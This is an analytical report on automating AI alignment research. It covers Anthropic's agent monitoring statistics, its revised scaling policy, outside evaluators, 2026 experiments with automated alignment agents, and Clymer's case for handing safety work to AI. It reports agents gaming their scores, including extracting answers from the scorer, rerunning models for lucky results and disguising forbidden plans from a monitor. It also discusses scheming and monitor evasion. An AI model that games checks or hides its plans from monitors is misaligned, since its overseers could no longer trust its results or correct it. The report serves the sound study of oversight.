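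Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how much human attention is available. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, Mint reports. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. Another system looks for slower-moving problems after the fact. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and roughly 50 of the most serious cases go to people.

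If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would work about five million hours a week, and people would receive one of these cases for every 100,000 hours of that work. Staff also see the output of the agents they supervise, so they read far more than 50 transcripts. But agents may behave well in front of their supervisors and badly elsewhere. When they do, Anthropic, like OpenAI, depends on automated systems to choose what people see.

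Anthropic also disclosed that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. AI-driven research therefore seems to focus more on safety than the company's research does overall, but about seven-eighths of its computing power still went to other work. Bowman's plan relies on a surge of AI-assisted safety research before models become broadly superhuman. How to divide computing power is a choice of priorities, and it may matter more for safety than whether Claude leads 26% or 40% of the work.

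### Judgements that people still make

Three months before the Index, Anthropic listed the judgements in which people still had the advantage: which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The list is close to OpenAI's list of what its people decide. Anthropic leaves these judgements to people because they are better at them for now, so this reason would no longer apply if Claude became the better judge.

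Anthropic has tested Claude on a limited version of this skill, choosing the next step in a research session. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the model's idea better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026.

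These moments flatter the models, because Anthropic selected them for the researcher's weak choices. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If p is the share of all moments that resemble the first set, the newer model would have the better idea in

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of cases. This passes one half only when p is above 68%, so researchers would have to be going astray about two times in three before it made sense to follow Claude's suggestion every time. At the moment it makes more sense for a researcher to read the suggestion and then choose. Even so, a rise of 13 points in five months is a reason not to count on the human advantage lasting.

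Anthropic expects the human role to keep narrowing. It predicts that once Claude's code is as good as an engineer's, people will only review code, and the speed of their reviews will limit the speed of the work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has already become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

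The company explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If people keep a share h of the original work and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose AI does its part a hundred times faster. If people only set direction, which was 5% of the original work, research goes about 17 times faster. If they also check results carefully, which raises their share to 20%, research goes about 5 times faster. A developer in a race would therefore be under pressure to check less carefully.

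Anthropic considers three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks is unlikely, progress stalls. It thinks it is probably heading toward the second, in which AI development is largely automated but people still set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people move to overseeing and verifying a "virtual lab" that AI runs.

Anthropic says it is least certain how alignment would go in that last case. The models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Or small misalignments could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. An AI that halted development would be making a decision that OpenAI says its people make now. Anthropic mentions this possibility but does not propose relying on it.

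In an internal discussion, one employee described already finding it hard to keep track: on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is a single remark, but it describes a failure at the one job that Bowman left to people in his second chapter.

### The scaling policy and the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs decisions about training and releasing models. As Bowman described it in 2024, the company would test for dangerous capabilities and pause deployment, further scaling or both if it could not show that its safeguards dealt with the risk. He wanted Anthropic to prepare for a pause of unknown length that might threaten its survival as a business.

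He also proposed a check on the wording, which he called the LeCun Test after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If the policy is well written, another developer that adopts it should behave safely, or at least fail visibly, even if the person carrying it out thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and drops the pledge to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The decision therefore depends partly on lead time, meaning how long the leading developer can slow down before a competitor catches up. This would be hard to reconcile with Bowman's test, because a sceptic in charge could point to a close competitor and carry on training, and outsiders would struggle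 to prove that the lead was large enough to allow a pause.

A good-faith argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. Greenblatt noted in 2024 that Anthropic could amend the policy with almost no downside if it ever triggered a clearly unwarranted pause. He expected developers to fail to meet any reasonable risk standard during the most dangerous period, and thought it important that they be very clear about how they were loosening their rules.

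The policy still requires more safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic must present its argument about automated research in the Risk Report. In the February 2026 report, the company argued, based partly on a survey of its staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

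METR (2026) reviewed this section and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR maintained the criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Neither review covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

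METR found that the argument for Opus 4.6's safety was weak, not that the model was dangerous. But the point about speed has become more pressing since then. According to Anthropic's own Index, Claude led a quarter of the research in August and had full autonomy over none of it. A test of whether AI can replace a researcher could give negative results throughout that period, even as each researcher directs more and more work and has less time to check it.

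In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It acknowledged that nobody has yet built a way to verify this, and that someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. OpenAI's pauses later that summer didn't require such an agreement, but they lasted only weeks and were responses to specific failures.

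### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, but he did not call for a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

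Amodei's proposal starts with embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

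Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would adopt them too.

An evaluator working alongside the researchers could fix some of the Index's weaknesses. They could rate a sample of the same work, ask the researcher whose choice the method was, and see how often staff send Claude's work back. They could also report whether anyone read the transcripts before approving a result, which outsiders can't learn from a published percentage.

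But evaluators of this kind only inform Anthropic's decisions. An evaluator who thinks a release is unsafe can report it, which may embarrass the company or alert a regulator, but Anthropic can still go ahead. In 2024 Bowman suggested a stronger remedy, in which Anthropic would commit to defer to outside organisations on decisions such as whether to release a model.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with embedded evaluators had begun. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. He now wanted to put evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, measures to pace the frontier, and speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had taken some first steps to follow these principles voluntarily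 and hoped to formalise them over time.

Amodei still considers it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development altogether. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint matters because the promise to stop depends on the company changing its mind, and Amodei does not say there what evidence would change it.

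Neither *The Checklist* nor *When AI builds itself* sets a condition for handing strategy to AI. Bowman comes closest when he requires a complete solution to alignment, or to something like corrigibility, before models become substantially superhuman. But that is a condition for entering the last chapter of his plan, in which he would pass the largest decisions to legitimate institutions. An AI at Level 5 of the Index does research tasks without people, but reaching that level would not give it permission to run the company. Amodei's speed limits are meant to prevent the situation in which whether to hand strategy to AI would be most urgent to decide.

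## What did people still decide in the experiments with automated alignment researchers?

The companies' plans cover little about who chooses the measure of success or how much freedom an AI has over method. Three experiments from 2026 are more informative. In two of them, people gave AI agents an alignment problem and a way to score the results. In the third, the agents themselves had to decide what evidence would answer a research question.

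### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that understand the work better than they do. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model (the teacher) train a stronger one (the student). The student learns from the teacher's answers, some of which are wrong, and the goal is for the student to end up much better than the teacher.

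In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student model was about eight times the size of the teacher.

The agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and C is the student's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct answers. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's answers, it has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.25.

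Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the two researchers would have brought the student to 64.6% and the agents to 79.4%.

The agents worked far more hours than the two researchers, who would have worked 112 hours between them at eight hours a day. The researchers were also tuning earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones. But the difference in hours is part of the agents' appeal, since a developer can buy another 800 hours of agent time far more easily than it can hire experienced researchers.

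People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as looking at the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score.

More detailed guidance made the results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed untested ideas into full training. Without those instructions, the agents ran a small test first and continued only if it worked. The researchers saw this in development runs and did not repeat them at full scale, but it suggests that people helped more by spreading the agents across different research directions than by telling them how to work.

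### How far the score could be trusted

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to maths problems and 0.47 on checking code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

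Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, and a single trial can't rule that out. Still, a developer who knew only the score of 0.97 would have expected a much larger gain.

The agents also exploited the measure. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both teacher and student unnecessary. Others retrained the same model with different random starting values and kept the version that happened to score best.

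The cleverest trick was to extract the test answers from the scoring system. Each question had two possible answers, and the agents could submit as often as they liked, so an agent could change a single answer and see whether the score went up or down. The agents did this for the questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar data did not always help, because some of the shortcuts worked there too. The researchers used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest to game.

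Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacks. Someone had to look at how an agent had earned its score, because the scoring system would have accepted the result. The inspection was manageable because people could still understand the agents' ideas, and checking those ideas took the researchers far less time than coming up with them would have. The researchers expect inspection to become harder if developers reward agents only for the outcome.

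### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong training is a stand-in for a future problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, turned to failures that models already show. They chose ten:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, where a model carries out a harmful request because of how the user disguised it
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output
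- power seeking
- deception, or saying something the model "knows" is false when under pressure
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, the researchers picked three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. This is like PGR, but with a perfect result as the ceiling. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47% but the geometric mean is 34%. If any share is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

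Four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, compared a few possible methods, chose one and wrote a short paper describing it before testing it. An AI monitor read the code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agent posted the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

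The monitor enforced rules that people had written. An agent could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy good behaviour from itself or a larger model. The scoring program also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

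That rule is lenient, because a model that scores 75% on 200 questions has a confidence interval of about six points on either side and could lose about 12 points and still pass. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the study, says the fixes did not degrade capabilities. Chen and colleagues are more careful and say that the rule excludes a collapse in capability but can't show that capability is unchanged.

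The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Most also held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI converses with a model to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result.

### How much depended on the benchmarks

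The success depended heavily on the benchmarks people had chosen. In a separate run on prompt injection, the researchers scored the agents on only one benchmark, and the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. If the researchers had relied on the first benchmark alone, they would have accepted a fix that did not carry over to the other two.

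A larger run showed a similar problem. Twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. The top version scored 48 points but refused too many harmless requests, so it failed a check that people had added in advance. The best version that passed scored 22. The researchers had added the check because they knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, but they could not have added one for a side effect that nobody had thought of.

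People chose the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and they read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before including it. The August version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version replaces that phrase with a comparison between pre-specified evaluations and open-ended human judgement. This is more accurate, because people still used their judgement, but they did so earlier, when choosing the benchmarks.

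### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result might well have fixed the idea soon afterwards. The later version of the paper calls the human ideas "one-shot", and Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

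For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, compared with 20% for the proposals of six human researchers. But the human figure is an average over all their ideas, good and bad, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

More surprisingly, agents did about equally well whether they developed a human idea or chose their own. The researchers tested each approach in 30 runs. Giving five agents five different human ideas on jailbreaks did not help either, and the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. Different starting directions had helped a lot in April, but those directions were vague, while the August ideas were specific. The August agents also had a literature survey, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

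### What the tests could miss

The August study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. They measured only three kinds of capability, so a method might have damaged others. Their benchmarks and Petri are proxies for how a model would behave in real use. They did not check whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks. Some failures are also so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, so the agents would have no score to improve.

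One proxy has already failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators, reports that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations missed severe misalignment in an unfinished model, which had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. The paper cites the case as a reason to let outsiders test alignment methods for themselves.

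The same limit applies to the August test that came closest to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was working to improve this audit score. It may have left problems that the audit does not test but the full training fixes.

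The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Claude models did both the cheating and the checking, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because the model tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

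### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when nobody gives them a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did well in the August study. The researchers who had written those papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

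One question was whether researchers could break down a chatbot's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data, without knowing the correct answers. Only the first is close to alignment research, but both require the agent to decide what would count as a good answer.

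Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and a separate budget for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

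The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The one studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then argued that no approach of this kind could work, although it had 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents also chose poor measures. The personality agent picked five traits, such as cheerful and formal, without much reason. It measured cheerfulness mainly by counting words from a list of cheerful words. But it had trained the model on cheerful text, so the count could go up even if only the model's vocabulary had changed. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this measure might be circular. In the August study, people would have chosen the measure, so the agent could not have made this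 mistake.

The agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. It's unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate.

These were mainly failures of judgement. The agents could do the work, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They were also mostly honest, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or invented results in the final papers. But they lacked a sense of when a small test is too weak to reject an idea and when a weak result should send them back to the beginning. A developer who let such an agent accept its own results might abandon a promising safety method because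 of an honest but badly designed experiment.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report failure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, most of the same problems appeared. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

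### Who made each decision

The list of seven decisions combined the choice of method with the choice of what counts as success. In the first two experiments, people decided what counted as success and left most of the choice of method to the agents.

| Experiment | Question | Measure of success | Method | Acceptance of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher, strong student | People | People | Agents, from vague directions | A program scored each attempt; people disqualified hacks and ran further tests |
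| Ten alignment failures | People | People | Agents, within fixed rules | A program and an AI monitor screened each attempt; people designed the checks |
| Unpublished research questions | People | Agents chose the tests; people set the standard for the paper | Agents | People rejected both papers |

Agents had some authority over which methods were accepted in August, because the monitor could block a method without asking anyone. But the monitor could not approve a method that scored badly, and people decided what the study as a whole had shown. Neither experiment let an agent put its method into a released model.

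A study of 936 agents from late 2026 gave agents more say over research questions. People chose broad themes, and each agent picked its own hypothesis and usually ran one study from start to finish. The resulting papers scored higher for rigour than comparable human papers, but the judges were AIs, so the scores deserve some caution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that people still had to read through the papers to work out which results mattered.

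Other tests had similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared seven models on 36 long research tasks and concluded that today's agents behave more like engineers improving a product than independent researchers. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to predict whether small experiments would succeed before running them, and found that they were worse at judging their own proposals.

The April and August results therefore support giving agents wide freedom over method, provided that people first set a measure they have good reason to trust and keep checking how the agents raise their scores on it. Both conditions matter because the score in the single-benchmark runs was genuine but measured too little, and the April agents found ways to raise a score without solving the problem.

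There is much less evidence for letting agents choose the questions or decide whether to accept results that a score can't settle. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the work into running alignment experiments, making particular models more aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The agents succeeded at the first two types after people had done the conceptual research. The argument that AI errors are hardest to find in work that people are bad at judging applies mainly to conceptual research.

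Developers seem to leave similar decisions to people. *rTaste* notes that METR assessed agent use inside four frontier AI companies and found no evidence that any relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. Anthropic's Automation Index could still rise considerably even if people kept making these decisions, because an agent can lead many experiments on questions that people have chosen.

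## When does Clymer's plan say that AI should replace human safety researchers?

In the 2026 experiments, people still made the final judgments about the results. Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher whose stated goal is to put himself out of a job, considers when AI should take over that role too. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he argues that a developer should replace its human safety researchers once AI agents are both more capable and more trustworthy than those researchers.

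Clymer aims to hand safety research to AI rather than align superintelligence directly, because people can test a weaker system more easily. He expects the AI to do most of the remaining work. Even if it had only six months to develop safe superintelligence, it would do about five years of human work at ten times human speed. It could also experiment on the systems it was trying to align.

### What passing the buck means

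Clymer says a developer has "passed the buck" to AI once AI agents do most of its AI software research and development and human oversight has little effect on safety, whether or not anyone decided on this. He expects people's influence to shrink gradually, so a company could pass the buck while its staff still approved every deployment. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the staff would keep their formal authority but lose their real authority.

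Clymer wants developers to hand safety research over to AI deliberately, after making the case that this is safer than continuing to rely on people. He calls this "passing the buck", but when a commenter objected that the phrase suggests dodging responsibility, he agreed that the connotation didn't fit.

### Three ways to do it

Clymer calls the work the AI takes over the "deferred task". In a one-time handoff, this is the whole job of creating safe superintelligence. The AI would choose the research questions, judge the results and decide when to train each larger model. People would give up nearly all of the first six decisions listed at the start of this report, keeping only the long-run questions of value and government.

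In an iterated handoff, the AI only has to build a more capable successor and hand its work over to it. The AI makes the same kinds of decisions, but only for one generation. One of those decisions is whether to trust the successor with its authority, so the people who approve the first handoff may have no say in later ones.

A developer could also ask an AI whether to trust it with either of these jobs, and the AI might run experiments before answering. Formally, this transfers the least authority, because the developer can ignore the advice. But a developer that follows advice it can't check is letting the AI decide how much authority it should have.

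Clymer compares the developer to a chief executive who needs someone to run an important project. She could hire an experienced manager, hire a recruiter to find one, or ask a credible friend who thinks he would be good at it. Clymer would prefer to combine these strategies. Even an honest adviser with good judgement might overlook something important, so Clymer wants human researchers to understand what the task they are handing to AI involves before they rely on the answer.

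### Better than the people it replaces

The capability condition requires the AI agents to be better than the people they replace at everything that matters for the task they take over. This might include engineering, conceptual work, anticipating threats and noticing where they could be wrong. Clymer thinks developers could check this fairly easily, with tests much like those for job applicants.

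The trust condition is harder to verify. It requires the agents to be about as safe as they appear and to remain at least as safe as human researchers until the task is finished. A highly capable but scheming AI could meet the capability condition and still fail the trust condition.

Both conditions compare the AI with people, who are not perfectly safe either. Clymer points out that human overseers might leak secrets, tamper with training data, collude with a misaligned AI or make mistakes. To keep the comparison manageable, he imagines the same organisation with AI agents in place of the researchers and asks only whether the agents would behave better.

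Meeting the conditions doesn't make the risk low. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe under human researchers and a 25% chance under AI agents. Passing the buck to the AI agents is safer, but it still leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. Clymer says he is comparing risks and not trying to estimate their absolute level.

The comparison also leaves out the option of postponing the task. If two years of further research would cut the risk to 10%, the developer should wait, even if the AI agents already meet both conditions.

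Developers may also be able to get much of the benefit without giving up oversight. In the comments on Clymer's follow-up post, *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025), one reader estimated that AIs with no interesting ideas of their own could speed up safety work five- to tenfold if they could do machine learning tasks that take about a week reliably, cheaply and fast. Another reader doubted that such tasks make up at least 90% of alignment research, which this speedup would require.

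### Why the AI might stay safe

Clymer's main argument for trust starts with an AI that has behaved better than human staff in tests resembling the deferred task. He thinks it would be odd for such an AI to behave far worse as soon as the task began, unless someone was trying to cause it. An outsider might trick the AI into misbehaving, or might have tampered with its training data. If the developer has ruled out both, the remaining possibility is that the AI is scheming, meaning that it behaved well in the tests only so that it would be given the task. So if the AI isn't scheming, it should be about as safe during the task as it was in the tests.

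A commenter objected that an AI can fail at a new task without having faked good behavior earlier. A kind, well-behaved musician might ruin the economy if put in charge of it, but nobody would conclude that he had been faking his kindness. Clymer replied that developers must establish the AI's skill separately, and that an AI trained to follow instructions need not solve new moral problems when the stakes are high. The commenter then asked whether these AIs weren't meant to make almost all the decisions about their successors. I think the commenter has the better argument, because instructions can't cover every choice in years of research.

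Tests that resemble the task may also be impossible, since the task could involve the equivalent of years of human work. Clymer therefore offers a version of the argument that only requires the AI agents to start out as safe as human researchers. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so the agents would question one another, look for signs of scheming and design harder tests as their work became harder. If they do this as well as people would at one step, they should be ready to do it equally well at the next.

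This works only if the agents don't all fail together. If they are copies of one model, a philosophical idea could spread among them and change their values, whereas a human overseer might have noticed and intervened. Clymer therefore requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than a human's failures are with an AI's. This is demanding, because Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share weights, data and training methods to share errors too.

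### Ten generations

A small risk at each step can add up. Suppose ten generations of AI follow one another, and each independently keeps its safety with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten do so is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

For the whole chain to have a 95% chance, each generation would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Clymer could answer that the probability might rise above 0.95 as each generation improves the safeguards it inherits. Greenblatt's plan relies on a related idea. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the probability that all ten stay safe is about 0.90.

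Clymer also thinks later work might repair small faults. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle nudge but goes over the rim after a hard one. He says he doesn't know whether alignment behaves like this, but AI agents could investigate the question as well as people could. Repair would also depend on the kind of fault, because a slightly careless generation of agents might notice and correct its carelessness, while a scheming one would have a reason to pass its goals on.

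The risk could also grow with each generation. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents produce more complex work and the number of ways to be misaligned increases. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and rises by half with each generation, the probability that all ten generations are safe is about 0.27. A developer can test the first generation before relying on it, but it would have to guess how the risk changes in later ones.

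The chain of AI generations could fail even if each one is honest. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next AI will also do alignment research, showing that it isn't scheming is not enough. Someone must also estimate whether its research can be checked well enough to support a sound judgement about the generation after it.

None of these probabilities is enough to determine whether Clymer's conditions hold, because he claims only that AI would preserve safety as well as people would. A 60% chance of preserving safety would meet that standard if human researchers had only a 55% chance.

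### Relying on earlier research

A developer could also base its trust on research that an AI did while still under human supervision. In Clymer's example, an AI simulates particular members of the safety team. The simulated researchers run thousands of experiments, equivalent to several years of human work, on whether the developer should hand safety work over to another AI. They conclude that it should, and that more work is unlikely to change their minds. Clymer argues that if the simulations are faithful, the real researchers would have little to add.

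The real researchers would spot-check this. They would read the main argument, pick one of its assumptions and ask whether the AI had considered a particular objection or run a particular experiment. The AI would point them to the relevant records. After enough good answers, they might accept that their own efforts would make little difference.

Clymer proposes that developers guard against a scheming AI by planting sabotage in the records and training other models to find it. Ideas the AI withheld are probably harder to catch than false results, because a withheld idea leaves no experiment in the records to inspect.

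Sampling also assumes that people can judge each piece of research separately. Clymer thinks this is largely true of today's AI safety literature, but sampling could miss a mistaken assumption that several papers share. Bowkis and colleagues argue that having an AI pick a few key papers doesn't solve the problem, because the developer must then trust the AI's choice. And when people find they have nothing more to contribute, they may have settled the question or only reached the limit of what they can judge.

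### Incentives and mutual checks

An AI might also behave well because it has something to gain by doing so. Clymer thinks that if a power-seeking AI offered a human auditor a share of its winnings, the auditor would probably report the offer, because she could lose her job and a decent life and couldn't count on the AI to keep its word. An AI auditor might have none of these reasons, especially if it expected the company to discard it after the project.

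Developers could supply some reasons by publicly promising early AI agents a share in the benefits of AI, paying them for catching misaligned agents, or keeping records so that later, aligned AIs could reward them. For this to work, the agents would have to believe the promises and respond to rewards roughly as people do. They would also need different goals, since an agent has little reason to report a misaligned one that shares its goals. Clymer considers incentives weaker evidence than alignment, but an extra precaution that might take little effort. He also suggests having AIs check one another, as a second layer of defence in case some are misaligned.

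### Hiring for a job you can't do

Clymer anticipates the objection that "passing the buck" to AI is like hiring for a job you don't know how to do. He admits that parts of his plan sound like hiring a recruiter to hire a recruiter to hire a project manager. But he thinks the comparison is misleading, because an ordinary employer can't delegate to someone who shares all her skills and knowledge of the situation. In his account, an AI would have all of these and more, and would repeatedly prove its developers wrong until they could see that it was more competent than they were.

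This reply is weaker for tasks that are hard to check, where a researcher may find the AI's correction convincing without being able to tell whether it is true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of plans to have AI solve alignment, pressed this point in an exchange collected on the forum LessWrong in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they should trust. He imagined a foundation that wants an AI to tell it if its forecast of AI progress is badly wrong. The foundation's judges keep awarding prizes to reassuring essays, so an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

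Clymer replied that the AI could take on longer work in stages. An AI that faithfully simulated an expert working for three months could create a simulation of the same expert working for six, which could create one working for twelve, and so on. Each would only have to assess something slightly beyond its own work. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, up to 140. Clymer accepted the description with "controlling" changed to "creating". He thinks the people at the start could trust the AIs at the end but not restrain them.

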